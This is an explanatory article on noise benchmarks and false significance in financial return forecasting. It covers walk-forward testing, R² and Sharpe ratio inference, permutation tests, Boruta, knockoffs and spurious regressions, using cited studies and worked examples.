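# Testing whether a predictive model beats random features: noise benchmarks and false significance in financial data

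## What makes a real forecast hard to tell from luck in financial data?

An asset's return is its gain or loss over a period, as a percentage of its price at the start. Over the past decade, researchers and investment firms have used machine learning to forecast returns. They fit a flexible model to decades of past data and use it to estimate which assets will do well next month. Such a model can also fit noise, meaning accidental patterns in the past data that will not recur. One check for this is a noise benchmark, in which the researcher trains the same model on columns of random numbers and sees whether it scores as well as it did on the real data. Forecasters need this check because of how they score their models and because the effects they hope to find are small.

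### The forecasting task

Features are a model's inputs, the variables whose values the forecaster knows when making the forecast, such as a company's size or its stock's return over the past year. The model forecasts a target, usually the asset's excess return, which is its return minus the return on a safe asset, such as a US Treasury bill, over the same period.

*LambdaRankIC* (Lin, Su and Yang, 2026) uses the standard setup. Each stock in each month has a list of features and a label, its future return, and the model turns the features into a score. An investor can then buy the highest-scoring stocks and short the lowest-scoring ones. Shorting a stock means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The resulting long-short portfolio earns the return on the bought stocks minus the return on the shorted ones, so movements of the whole market largely cancel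 out. A common version buys the top tenth of stocks and shorts the bottom tenth.

Much later work starts from *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018), which covers nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. It uses 920 features for each stock and month: 94 company characteristics, the products of those characteristics with eight economy-wide variables, and 74 industry indicators. It treats each return as the sum of the return expected given the features and a remainder due to news. A forecast can go wrong because the model is too simple to express the true relation, or because limited data give poor estimates of its parameters. Better modelling and more data help with both problems, but neither makes the news predictable, and news accounts for by far the larger part of stock returns. Competition between investors keeps the predictable part small, because if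 many of them could foresee a rise in a stock, they would buy it now and the price would rise now.

### Testing in order of time

A model with 920 features can match the past closely and still forecast poorly. Researchers therefore fit it on one stretch of data, the training period, and score it on another, the test period. With returns, the test period has to come later, because shuffling the months at random could let a model predict 2008 using data from 2009, which no investor had at the time.

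The usual solution is walk-forward testing, in which the researcher fits the model, tests it on the period that follows, then moves forward in time and repeats. *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (2026) used this method on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. For each of 800 trading days, the model trained on all earlier days in the data and then forecast that day. The training data can either grow in this way, which *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) calls an expanding window, or keep a fixed length and slide forward.

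Most pipelines (all the steps from raw data to reported result) also need a validation period between training and testing. Researchers use it to choose settings such as how strongly to penalise complicated models. Gu and colleagues started with 18 years for training, 12 for validation and 30 for testing, and refitted once a year. *Calibration Bets on the Past* (2026) uses a sliding schedule of seven years for training, one for validation and one for testing. For the test year 2025, the researchers train the model on 2017–2023 and tune it on 2024.

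Keeping the years in order does not by itself prevent data leakage, the use of information that was not available when the forecast would have been made. The models in *Calibration Bets on the Past* forecast returns over five days, so a forecast made on the last trading day of December has its outcome in January. The paper assigned each forecast to a period by the date its outcome was complete, which kept test-year returns out of training and tuning. Features can also leak, because companies publish their accounts months after the period they cover. Gu and colleagues therefore assumed a delay of at least four months for quarterly figures and six for annual ones.

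### Three measures of success

The out-of-sample R² measures the accuracy of the forecasts themselves. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, computed it for forecasts of the US stock market as

R² = 1 − Σ(rₜ − r̂ₜ)² / Σ(rₜ − r̄ₜ)²

where rₜ is the actual return in period t, r̂ₜ is the model's forecast and r̄ₜ is the historical mean, the average of all returns up to the period before. The sums run over the test period. A value of 1% means that the model's squared errors were 1% smaller than those of someone who always forecast the historical mean, and a negative value means that they were larger. Negative values are common. If returns are truly unpredictable, the expected R² is itself slightly below zero, because the model has to estimate extra parameters and gets nothing for them.

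A forecast's R² depends heavily on the benchmark in the denominator. Gu and colleagues replaced the historical mean with a forecast of zero, reasoning that an individual stock's average past return is so erratic that it is easy to beat. Measured against the historical mean, the monthly R² of all their models would have been roughly three percentage points higher, several times the size of the effect they were looking for.

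The Sharpe ratio measures what a strategy earned for the risk it took. If m is the average monthly excess return and s is the standard deviation of those returns, a measure of how widely they scatter around their average, then

annual Sharpe ratio = √12 × m / s

The t-statistic asks whether the average could be an accident. It is an estimate divided by its standard error, which is the amount by which the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another by chance. For the average return over T months,

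t = m / (s / √T)

A t-statistic is used to test a null hypothesis, which for a trading strategy is usually that the true average excess return is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. People often misread it as the probability that the strategy is worthless. A one-sided p-value counts only results at least as good as the observed one. A two-sided p-value also counts losses at least as large, and Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, prefer it for long-short strategies because an investor can always swap the two sides. A t-statistic of 2 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.05, the traditional threshold for significance.

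### How weak the signal is

The best models in Gu and colleagues' study, decision trees and neural networks, reached a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.33% to 0.40% for individual stocks. An ordinary linear regression on all 920 features scored −3.46%, far worse than forecasting zero for every stock in every month.

To put 0.40% in perspective, suppose a forecast of zero typically misses a stock's monthly return by 15 percentage points. The model would cut the typical miss to 14.97 points. Its forecasts would have a correlation of about 0.06 with actual returns, and if returns followed a bell curve centred on zero, it would get the direction right about 52 times in 100.

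*Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (Barendse and Cheng, 2026) used the same features and extended the test period to 2021. Its nine models scored between 0.07% and 0.33%, again measured against a forecast of zero. The best model in the original study, a network with three hidden layers, fell from 0.40% to 0.16%, and a network with a single layer did best. Barendse and Cheng also changed how they penalised complexity in the networks, so the extra five years may not be the cause. Either way, modest changes to a well-known method cut the three-layer network's score by more than half.

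Daily returns are even harder to predict. In *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* (2026), the best network's forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.0106 with the next day's returns, explaining about 0.01% of the variation. Another model's correlation was slightly negative.

Small numbers like these can still be worth money. Campbell and Thompson showed that a monthly R² should be judged by dividing it by the square of the market's monthly Sharpe ratio. For US stocks since 1871 that ratio was 0.108, and its square is about 1.2%. One of their forecasts, from a smoothed ratio of company earnings to share prices, had an R² of 0.43%. An investor who used it could have raised a portfolio's average monthly return by about 36% (0.43/1.2). By the same reasoning, a regression with a large R² "would be too profitable to believe", as Campbell and Thompson put it, because somebody should already have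 taken the profits.

Credible signals in financial data are weak, so they take a long time to detect. In a regression with one feature, the t-statistic is roughly √(T × R²), where T is the number of observations and R² is the share of variation the feature explains. A feature that truly explained 0.43% of the monthly variation in the market's return would need about 930 months, or 78 years, of data to reach an expected t-statistic of 2.

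Forecasting thousands of stocks at once helps, because a long-short portfolio averages out news about individual companies across hundreds of holdings. Gu and colleagues' forecasts had an R² of 0.40% and produced an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.35 with larger companies weighted more heavily, and 2.45 with all stocks weighted equally. But stocks move together, and so do their features, so ten times as many stocks provide much less than ten times as much evidence. Barendse and Cheng's test period had 2.86 million stock-month observations from only 420 months. They also simulated markets where they knew the true Sharpe ratio of a market-timing strategy. In one set of simulations, a conventional test with a 5% error rate wrongly rejected the true value 6.9% of the time with 50 stocks and 54.4% of the time with 500. Adding stocks made the portfolio's return less noisy and narrowed the test's margin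 of error, but much of the error in the underlying forecasts remained.

### How many years a Sharpe ratio needs

The Sharpe ratio and the t-statistic both contain m / s, so one converts into the other. Over Y years there are 12Y months, and

t = (m / s) × √(12Y) = (√12 × m / s) × √Y = annual Sharpe ratio × √Y

Multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 to annualize it assumes that one month's return doesn't help predict the next. The annual return then has 12 times the monthly average but only √12 times the monthly standard deviation. Harvey and Liu also assume that returns follow a bell curve. Real returns fit both assumptions only roughly, so the rule is an approximation.

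A true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is close to what investors get from holding the market. Barendse and Cheng report 0.52 to 0.61 for three broad US stock portfolios between 1987 and 2021. For a strategy with a ratio of 0.5, the expected t-statistic after Y years is 0.5 × √Y, which reaches 2 after 16 years. The actual t-statistic varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 1, so after 16 years the strategy still has an even chance of falling short of 2. An 80% chance of clearing that threshold requires an expected t-statistic of about 2.84, which takes 32 years.

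| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t is 2 | Years for an 80% chance that t exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 129 |
| 0.50 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 14 |
| 1.00 | 4 | 8 |

The wait can be longer when the strategy comes from a fitted model. One of the neural networks that Barendse and Cheng used to time the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.492 over 35 years. The rule above gives t = 2.9, and a standard error that allows for correlation between neighbouring months gives 2.50. Barendse and Cheng then estimated the Sharpe ratio the strategy would have if its forecasts were exactly right, allowing for the added uncertainty from forecast error. The estimate barely changed, at 0.487, but t fell to 1.78, below the usual threshold.

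### An example

In this invented example, a pipeline builds a long-short stock strategy in 20 settings, which might differ in their features or in how long they hold each stock. It backtests each one by simulating its performance on the same 240 months of past data, then reports the setting with the highest Sharpe ratio, 0.60 a year. The results of the 20 settings are assumed to be independent to keep the arithmetic simple, though real settings usually overlap.

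If the winning strategy's returns have a standard deviation of 10% a year, its Sharpe ratio of 0.60 means it earned 6% a year on average, or 0.5% a month with a monthly standard deviation of 2.9%. The standard error of that monthly average is 2.9% / √240, or 0.19%, so t is about 2.7. Multiplying the annual Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years, 0.60 × √20, gives the same answer. If the true average return were zero, a single strategy would do at least this well about 4 times in 1,000, a one-sided p-value of 0.004. A 95% range for the true Sharpe ratio runs from about 0.16 to 1.04, so the strategy could be hardly worth trading or very good.

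The p-value of 0.004 is well below the traditional threshold, but it is valid only for a strategy chosen before anyone looked at its returns. The pipeline chose this one because it performed best of 20. The figures so far don't show whether it would keep earning money.

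## How is a model trained on real features compared with one trained on noise?

A noise benchmark can correct the example's p-value of 0.004 for the other 19 settings tried, because it repeats the whole search on random features. Running it many times gives the null distribution, which is the spread of scores the pipeline gets when the features have no predictive value. The researcher then checks where the real score falls in that distribution.

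### The procedure

1. Fix the pipeline and the score. Write down every step, and choose one number to judge the result by, such as the Sharpe ratio or the out-of-sample R². If the real model averages the forecasts of ten neural networks, every noise run must average ten as well.
2. Replace every real feature with noise. For each feature, stock and month, draw a new random number between 0 and 1, in the training, validation and test periods alike. Leave the returns, the dates and the list of stocks as they are.
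3. Rerun the whole pipeline on the noise features, including feature selection, tuning and the choice of which result to report. Record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, with fresh random numbers each time.
5. Count the noise runs that scored at least as well as the real run. If there are k of them, then p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

In the running example, each noise run backtests all 20 settings on random features and keeps the highest Sharpe ratio. Suppose that in 69 of 999 noise runs, the best setting reaches 0.60 or more. Then p = (69 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.07. A search through useless features produces a result this good about one time in 14, so the strategy misses the usual 5% threshold. It would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 0.63 to pass. Because the 20 settings are independent, a short formula gives the same 0.07, but noise runs also work when the settings overlap and the formula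 doesn't apply.

The example needs 999 × 20 = 19,980 backtests, which would take one machine about two weeks at a minute each. The runs don't depend on each other, so a researcher can spread them over many machines.

The 1 in the formula for p is for the real run. If the real features are as useless as the noise, the real run is one more draw from the same distribution, and its score is equally likely to take any place among the 1,000. It then has a 70 in 1,000 chance of ranking 70th or better. This holds only if the noise resembles the real features in everything that affects the score except their connection to the returns.

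The formula also keeps p from falling below 0.05 with 19 noise runs and below 0.001 with 999. Using few runs makes p less precise. If the true value is 0.07, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.008 with 999 runs and 0.026 with 99, so a researcher who stopped at 99 could easily get 0.04 or 0.10.

This procedure resembles the permutation test, in which the researcher shuffles the outcomes and leaves the features unchanged. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) examines such tests for classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. Shuffling the category labels gives a null distribution for the classifier's accuracy, and a real score far outside it suggests that the classifier has found a connection between features and labels. Shuffling returns would also break any such connection, but it would break up the clusters of calm and turbulent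 months too. Replacing the features keeps the returns in their original order.

How much of the training and scoring to repeat on shuffled labels depends on the claim being tested. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) considers a classifier trained on half of the data and scored on the other half. Training it once and shuffling only the labels in the scoring half tests whether that particular classifier beats chance. Shuffling all the labels and training a new classifier each time tests whether the method can learn anything from these data. A claim that a pipeline has found something predictable in returns needs the second test.

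### A stock market example

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, compared a model that forecasts the US stock market monthly with the same model trained on noise. The model turns 15 economic predictors into 12,000 features and fits a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to the latest 12 months. In each of 100 noise runs, they replaced the features in every training window with a block of features from a randomly chosen period and kept the returns unchanged. They also chose the penalty again each time, picking the value that best forecast the last month of the window. The real model's Sharpe ratio was at the 33rd percentile of the noise runs, so about two-thirds of them did better.

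The noise runs also showed that zero can be the wrong benchmark. Guo and colleagues calculated each strategy's alpha, the part of its average return that its exposure to the market doesn't explain. The real model's alpha had a t-statistic of 2.82, which looks significant, but in 95% of the noise runs the t-statistic was above 2.81. With useless features and a heavy penalty, the model forecasts roughly the average return of the past 12 months, and before 1975 that average was a fairly good guide to when to hold stocks. This advantage didn't come from the real features, because the noise-trained copies had it too.

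### Choosing the scale of the noise

Uniform random numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They suit stock data because researchers often convert features to ranks. Gu and colleagues ranked stocks on each characteristic every month and spread the ranks evenly between −1 and 1. Ranking stops a few extreme values from dominating the fit and gives every characteristic the same flat distribution. Columns of ranks and uniform numbers on the same scale therefore have almost the same histogram, though real characteristics usually change much more slowly from month to month.

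The shape of the noise distribution hardly matters for decision trees. A tree splits observations at thresholds, such as whether a stock's size rank is above 0.7, so only the order of the values affects the groups. Squaring every rank would move that threshold to 0.49 but leave the same two groups. Uniform noise and bell-curve noise therefore give a tree the same opportunities to overfit. The number of distinct values matters more, because a tree can split a column of zeros and ones in only one place but a column of uniform numbers in thousands. A yes-or-no feature, such as one of the 74 industry indicators in Gu and colleagues' data, should therefore be compared with random zeros and ones.

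A neural network multiplies each input by a weight, so the size of the inputs affects how it learns. Many pipelines rescale real features to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while uniform numbers between 0 and 1 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Without the same rescaling, a weight on a noise input has to be about 3.5 times as large to have the same effect on the forecast, and a penalty on squared weights becomes 12 times as large. The noise-trained network then overfits less than the real one could, which makes the real model look better than it should. Subtracting 0.5 from each random number and multiplying by √12, about 3.46, puts the noise on the same scale as the real features. Penalised linear regressions need the same correction.

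### Common errors

Beating a single noise model is weak evidence that the real features are useful, because a model trained on worthless features would also win half the time. In *Can You Beat Random Numbers?*, robo_boi, a participant in the hedge fund Numerai's stock-forecasting tournament, describes submitting random numbers between 0 and 1 as forecasts and planning to drop any model that couldn't beat them. At one point the random numbers ranked 71st in the tournament on a measure of correlation with later returns. Other participants replied that even good forecasts there have correlations of only about 0.03, so random ones can look competitive for a long time. One suggested submitting ten sets of random numbers to see how widely their scores varied. Random forecasts involve no training or tuning, so even ten sets would test only the forecasts, not the search that produced the real model.

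Doing many noise runs doesn't help much if the researcher compares the real score only with their average. In the example, the noise runs average a Sharpe ratio of about 0.42, because each reports the best of 20 attempts. The real score of 0.60 is clearly higher, but nearly half of the noise runs also beat the average.

The gap of 0.18 is meaningful only relative to the spread of the noise runs. Their standard deviation in the example is about 0.12, so the real score is 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation had been 0.05, the same gap would have been strong evidence. An easy mistake is to divide the gap by the standard error of the noise average, which is 0.12 / √999, or about 0.004. This puts the real score more than 40 standard errors above the average. The standard error measures only how precisely the researcher knows the average noise score. It shrinks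 as noise runs are added, so the ratio grows even though the evidence about the real features stays the same. Counting the runs that reach 0.60 avoids this mistake and works for any distribution of noise scores.

In the example, the most damaging mistake is leaving the search out of the noise runs. If the researcher trains noise models only in the winning setting, each noise run gets one attempt, while the real pipeline had 20. Only about 4 in 999 noise runs then reach 0.60. The resulting p-value is 0.005, almost the same as the 0.004 calculated without accounting for the search.

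The same thing can happen when a researcher tunes a single model. A penalty tuned on the real features may be too weak for noise, and a noise-trained model that keeps it will then make wild forecasts and get an out-of-sample R² far below zero. A model trained on the real features would easily beat it, even if it had only learned to forecast the historical mean. Retuning the penalty on noise would usually strengthen it and remove the difference.

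Even a careful researcher can repeat most of the model search on noise but leave out one choice. Andrade (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Predicts Parkinson's Disease Severity*, used brain scans and clinical data from 28 people, 24 of them with Parkinson's disease, to predict how severe their movement symptoms were. For each of 13 sets of features, Andrade trained four types of model and picked the best, then shuffled the severity scores 200 times and repeated all the tuning for that type, but not the choice among the four. For the weakest set of features, 9 of the 200 shuffled runs did at least as well as the real one, which gave p = 10/201, or 0.0498. Picking the best of the four types in each shuffled run could have raised that count but not lowered it, and one more such run would have raised p to 0.055.

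### Judging features one at a time

Replacing every feature with noise tests the pipeline as a whole, but it doesn't identify the features responsible for a good score. To find those, a researcher can add random columns to the real features and train one model on all of them. A real feature that the model uses no more than the random columns has probably contributed nothing.

*Feature Selection with the Boruta Package* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2010) describes Boruta, a method for comparing real features with noise. It uses a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. To measure a feature's importance, Boruta shuffles the feature's values and records how much accuracy each tree loses. The importance score is the average loss divided by its standard deviation across trees.

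1. Make a shuffled copy of every feature, called a shadow feature. It has the same values as the original but no connection to the outcome.
2. Train a random forest on the real and shadow features together, and score them all.
3. Record a hit for every real feature that scores higher than the best shadow feature.
4. Repeat with newly shuffled copies. Confirm features that do significantly better than the best shadow, and drop those that do significantly worse.
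5. Stop after reaching a decision on every feature, or after a set number of forests.

The comparison with the best shadow serves the same purpose as keeping the best of 20 settings in each noise run. Among hundreds of useless columns, a few will score well by luck, so a real feature has to beat the highest-scoring one. Repeating the comparison also matters. In a set of ozone measurements, Kursa and Rudnicki found that the highest score a random column reached in a single forest exceeded the highest scores of two features that Boruta eventually confirmed.

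Boruta was also tested on artificial data with 2,000 cases, 20 informative features and 480 columns of uniform noise. After 51 forests, it had confirmed 20 features and rejected the other 480. Forests trained only on the confirmed features made errors on about 10% of cases held back for testing, against 29% for forests trained on all 500 columns.

Boruta doesn't guarantee a particular error rate, and Kursa and Rudnicki call it a heuristic. It also keeps redundant features. If profits were related to returns and sales moved closely with profits, Boruta could confirm both, even if sales added no information beyond profits. Kursa and Rudnicki didn't test it on financial returns. In that setting, shuffling also removes a feature's slow movement over time, which can make the shadow features too easy to beat.

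### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are fake features that imitate the real ones more closely than random noise does. They come with a guarantee about the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the features selected. The original method, in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), covers linear models with at least as many observations as features. *High-Dimensional Knockoffs Inference for Time Series Data* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version, model-X knockoffs, which allows any number of features and any relationship between features and outcome.

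Model-X knockoffs must meet two conditions. Once the real features are known, the knockoffs must give no further information about the outcome. Swapping any of the real features with their knockoffs must also leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. A knockoff of company size therefore has the same correlation with every other characteristic as company size does, which a shuffled copy would not.

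1. Build one knockoff for each real feature.
2. Train one model on the real features and the knockoffs. For each real feature, calculate W, its importance minus the importance of its knockoff.
3. For a chosen cutoff c, count the features with W at or below −c. A useless feature is equally likely to have a positive or a negative W, so this count estimates how many useless features have a W of c or more.
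4. Find the smallest c for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −c) / (number with W ≥ c) is no more than the target rate, and select the features with W ≥ c.

If 30 features have a W of at least c and 2 have a W of −c or below, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 2)/30, or 10%. The rule works badly when only a few features matter. With a target of 10%, it selects either no features or at least ten, because the 1 in the numerator puts the estimate for any shorter list above 10%.

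The guarantee assumes that the observations are independent and that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the features. Time series usually break both assumptions. Chi and colleagues showed that when neighbouring observations depend on each other, the method in general no longer controls the false discovery rate. Knowing the joint distribution is also unrealistic. If the features are past returns, a researcher who knew it would already know which past returns help predict the next one and wouldn't need the test.

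They divide the data into subsamples of widely spaced observations, run knockoffs on each and combine the results using e-values, a measure of evidence that researchers can average even when the tests are related. This brings the false discovery rate back under control as the amount of data grows. But financial histories are short, and taking every twelfth month of the 240 in the example would leave 20 observations in each subsample. The combined method can also select no features.

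### Knockoffs on financial data

Knockoffs have done well on problems where the connection is strong and the right answer is known. Challet, Bongiorno and Pelletier (2021), in *Financial factors selection with knockoffs*, used them to find which stocks explain the same-day returns of XLE, a fund that tracks US energy companies. A correct selection contains only energy stocks. They drew random sets of 500 US stocks, fitted a year of daily returns at a time, and found that the share of wrong selections was close to the target for mid-range targets.

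*Asymptotically Optimal Knockoff Statistics via the Masked Likelihood Ratio* (2022) extends the test to ten sector funds, with about 500 candidate stocks, 2,300 days of returns and a target false discovery rate of 5%. Its new measure of importance led to 35% or 78% more selections than a common alternative, depending on how the knockoffs were built, and to more than five times as many as another. A poor measure can therefore miss most of the relevant stocks even when the false discovery rate is controlled.

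Forecasting returns is much harder than explaining same-day returns. Challet and colleagues also tried to predict the future returns of each of 200 US stocks from the past returns of the others. In one period, a target of 30% produced a dense network of predictive links between stocks, a target of 20% produced far fewer links, and a target of 10% produced almost none. The 30% network came from 100 runs per stock and the 20% network from ten, so the target may not explain the whole difference between them.

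Because knockoffs are random and a single run often selected nothing, Challet and colleagues repeated the runs and kept every link that appeared in any of them. The guarantee on the share of false links covers only a single run, so the share in the pooled network could be well above the target. A long-short portfolio based on the links made money at first but levelled off from about 2012. The researchers don't regard this as a proper backtest, because it ignores trading costs and assumes an investor could trade at the same closing prices used to make the forecasts.

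Görgen, Nazemi and Schienle (2022), in *Robust Knockoffs for Controlling False Discoveries*, applied a modified knockoff method to bond recovery rates, the share of their money that investors get back when a company defaults. Many of the features were highly correlated, which makes a single selection unstable, so they combined selections from repeated subsamples and a range of target false discovery rates. A model using only the selected features forecast new data about as well as machine learning models using all of them. Recovery rates are probably easier to forecast than returns, because investors can't trade away patterns in them as directly.

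### A noise variable in exchange rate forecasts

*Using Twitter to Model the EUR/USD Exchange Rate* (Janetzko, 2014) used a noise feature as a control when testing whether tweets about the euro crisis could predict the euro's price in dollars. The data covered 636 days from January 2012 to September 2013. Janetzko counted the tweets mentioning each of 594 words and phrases every day, then kept 17 after dropping those whose counts hardly varied. Each of the 17 had its own model, which combined its tweet count with patterns in past exchange rates. An eighteenth model used a noise feature called Rand, which Janetzko made by drawing values at random from the 17 real series. The usual benchmark for exchange rates is a random walk, which forecasts that tomorrow's rate will equal today's.

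All 17 words fitted the data better than the random walk, but only "debt" fitted better than Rand. Rand also beat the random walk, so much of the improvement must have come from the rest of the model. A researcher who had used only the random walk as a benchmark would have credited the improvement to the tweets.

Janetzko then forecast days that the models had not seen, using 32 different lengths of training window. Rand ranked fourth of the 18 features on average squared error, behind "risk", "Italy" and "SP" (the rating agency Standard & Poor's). "Risk" and "SP" each beat both the random walk and Rand in 19 of the 32 windows. Janetzko concluded that tweets could predict the exchange rate, contrary to the theory that prices already reflect all public information.

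The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because 17 words were compared with only one noise feature. If all 18 were equally useless, Rand would be equally likely to have any rank, and at least three words would beat it 83% of the time. The 32 windows also came from the same 636 days and forecast many of the same days, so 19 wins are much weaker evidence than 19 independent wins. Janetzko describes the forecasts as "ex post", which usually means the model used the actual tweet count for the day it was forecasting. A trader would not have had that number the day before.

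A stronger test would put 17 noise features through the same comparison and record how many windows the best one won. Repeating this several hundred times would show how often the best noise feature wins 19 or more windows.

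## Which kind of noise makes a fair comparison?

Independent uniform random numbers can match the scale of ranked stock features, but real features such as company size change slowly and are correlated with one another. Large companies, for example, tend to be heavily traded and have steadier prices. Depending on the pipeline, these differences can make the noise too easy or too hard to beat.

### Six ways to build a null

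Every noise benchmark breaks the link between features and returns. The common designs differ in what else they break.

| Design | What it keeps | What it breaks besides the link | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform features | Returns; number and scale of features | Slow movement of features; overlap between them | Too easy if features move slowly, too hard if the pipeline searches many overlapping ones |
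| Shuffled returns | Features, with their overlap and slow movement | Order of returns, including calm and turbulent spells | Unrealistic returns |
| Shuffled features | Each feature's set of values | Slow movement; overlap, if each column is shuffled separately | Much the same as for uniform noise |
| Features shifted in time or resampled in blocks | Returns; overlap; most of the slow movement | Dates of the features | Few distinct shifts; short ones leave part of the link |
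| Noise with matched autocorrelation | Returns; slow movement; overlap, if built in | Jumps, gaps and other irregularities | Only as good as the model that generates it |
| Synthetic returns | Whatever the simulation includes | The real return history | Says nothing about the real market |

A researcher can move all of a month's stock returns together to a new date, or shuffle each stock's return in each month separately. Separate shuffling also removes the tendency of stocks to rise and fall together, so millions of related observations become independent. The out-of-sample R² then varies too little between noise runs, which makes an ordinary result look exceptional. Similarly, shuffling each feature column separately destroys the overlap between columns, which is preserved when all of a month's columns move together.

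### Two benchmarks from chemistry

Chemists have compared some of these designs directly. Their quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models predict a compound's biological activity from descriptors, which are numerical measures of properties such as fat solubility. A typical study has a few dozen compounds and even more descriptors, and a search picks the three or four descriptors that fit best.

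Rücker, Rücker and Meringer (2007), in *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR*, repeated such searches on meaningless data and recorded the highest r², the share of variation in activity that a regression explains. They shuffled the activities or replaced them with random numbers, and used either the real descriptors or columns of random numbers. The average highest r² was lower with the real descriptors than with random columns, and it was the same whether the activities were shuffled or replaced.

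Real descriptors are correlated, so searching through them gives fewer chances of a lucky match than searching through the same number of independent columns. If 50 descriptors form ten groups of five near-copies, a search through them has roughly ten distinct chances of matching a meaningless outcome, while a search through 50 independent columns has 50. This gap disappears without a search, because a regression on k columns chosen in advance explains on average k/(n − 1) of the variation in n random outcomes drawn from a normal distribution, however strongly the columns are correlated.

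Kubinyi, in *Validation and Predictivity of QSAR Models*, measured the effect of the search on a well-known set of 31 compounds and 53 descriptors. There are 317,682 possible regressions with up to four of those descriptors, and the best had an F value of 23.27. The F value compares the variation a regression explains with what it leaves unexplained, so higher is better. Kubinyi shuffled the activities 1,000 times:

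- With only the three descriptors of the winning model available, 95% of the shuffled runs had F values below 6.6.
- With the whole search repeated in each run, the 95% limit rose to 12.3.
- With random numbers in place of the activities, the descriptors or both, it was at most 16.3.

The limit also rose with the size of the pool, from 13.0 with 30 random columns to 15.8 with 50 and 18.1 with 80. Kubinyi estimated that a search through 120 to 150 random columns would beat the real model more than 5% of the time.

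Rücker and colleagues recommend comparing a model's r² with both benchmarks. If the r² is below both, a search through meaningless data typically does as well, and the model has no support. If it is above both, the search alone is an unlikely explanation. An r² between the two is harder to interpret. The model fits better than the same descriptors fit shuffled activities, but an equal number of independent random columns would have fitted just as well. This still counts in the model's favour, because shuffling the activities reproduces the search that took place, provided the pool includes every descriptor the chemist tried. If the chemist had already dropped some, the lower benchmark is too low and the higher one is safer. Both benchmarks are averages, so a significance test needs an upper limit instead, such as Kubinyi's 95% limit.

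Part of this lesson applies to finance, where features also overlap heavily. Of the 920 features in Gu and colleagues' study, 846 came from 94 company characteristics. If a pipeline tries many features and reports whichever did best in the test period, independent noise gives it more distinct attempts than real features do, so the benchmark will be too high.

However, forecasters usually choose features on early data and score them on later data, which can reverse the effect. Extra distinct columns then give the model more ways to overfit during training without helping it afterwards, which can lower its out-of-sample R². Kubinyi's results show how much the two kinds of score can differ. Kubinyi repeatedly chose the best regression for 21 of the compounds and used it to forecast the other 10. About three-quarters of these regressions scored above 0.6 in cross-validation within the 21 compounds,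 but only 44% forecast the other 10 better than their average activity did.

Shuffling also causes a serious problem in finance that it doesn't cause in chemistry. Financial features often drift slowly from month to month, and shuffling the months destroys that pattern. Chemical compounds have no natural order, so shuffling them loses nothing.

### Why slow features need slow noise

A variable's autocorrelation is its correlation with its own earlier values. A variable with a monthly autocorrelation close to 1 is persistent, meaning it changes slowly. An extreme case is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step.

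Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of independent random walks with 50 values each and regressed one on the other. A conventional test at the 5% level should be significant for about 5 of 100 such pairs, but it was significant for about three-quarters of them. The average absolute t-statistic was 4.5 instead of the expected 0.8. With five unrelated random walks as explanatory variables, the test was significant 96% of the time. When they regressed the changes in the series instead of their levels, the rate fell to between 2% and 10%.

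The test fails because it treats the 50 values as 50 independent observations. A random walk moves in long swings, so a sample contains only a few independent movements, and the movements of two walks often line up by chance.

Returns are not random walks, and this month's return is a weak predictor of next month's. But expected returns may still change slowly, for instance if investors demand higher returns throughout a long recession. Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2002), in *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?*, simulated this case. Each month's return was the sum of a persistent expected return and unpredictable news. The analyst couldn't see the expected return and instead regressed returns on an unrelated but equally persistent feature.

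The size of the distortion follows from how the two series line up. Let R² be the share of the variation in returns that comes from the expected return, and let q be the autocorrelation of the expected return multiplied by that of the feature. In a long sample, the ordinary t-statistic of an unrelated feature has a standard deviation of about

√(1 + 2R² × q / (1 − q))

when it should have a standard deviation of 1. If R² is 10% and both autocorrelations are 0.99, the result is 3.3, so the 5% threshold should be about 6.5 instead of 1.96. Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2003), in *Is Stock Return Predictability Spurious?*, found a threshold of 6.08 in simulations of this case with 2,000 months. With 350 months it was 4.04, so more data made the problem worse.

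Researchers often use Newey–West standard errors, which allow for correlation between neighbouring months, but these help only partly. The table gives the thresholds from the 2002 simulations, which used Newey–West errors with 824 months of data and 10,000 trials per case.

| Autocorrelation of feature and expected return | Threshold for t if R² is 1% | Threshold for t if R² is 10% |
|---|---|---|
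| 0 | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| 0.50 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.90 | 2.07 | 2.38 |
| 0.95 | 2.15 | 2.73 |
| 0.98 | 2.36 | 3.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.50 | 4.45 |

Ferson and colleagues concentrate on a true R² of 10%. Forecasters usually achieve only a fraction of 1%, though a forecast built from the wrong features would understate the true figure. Nobody can observe the expected return, so it is uncertain which column of the table applies.

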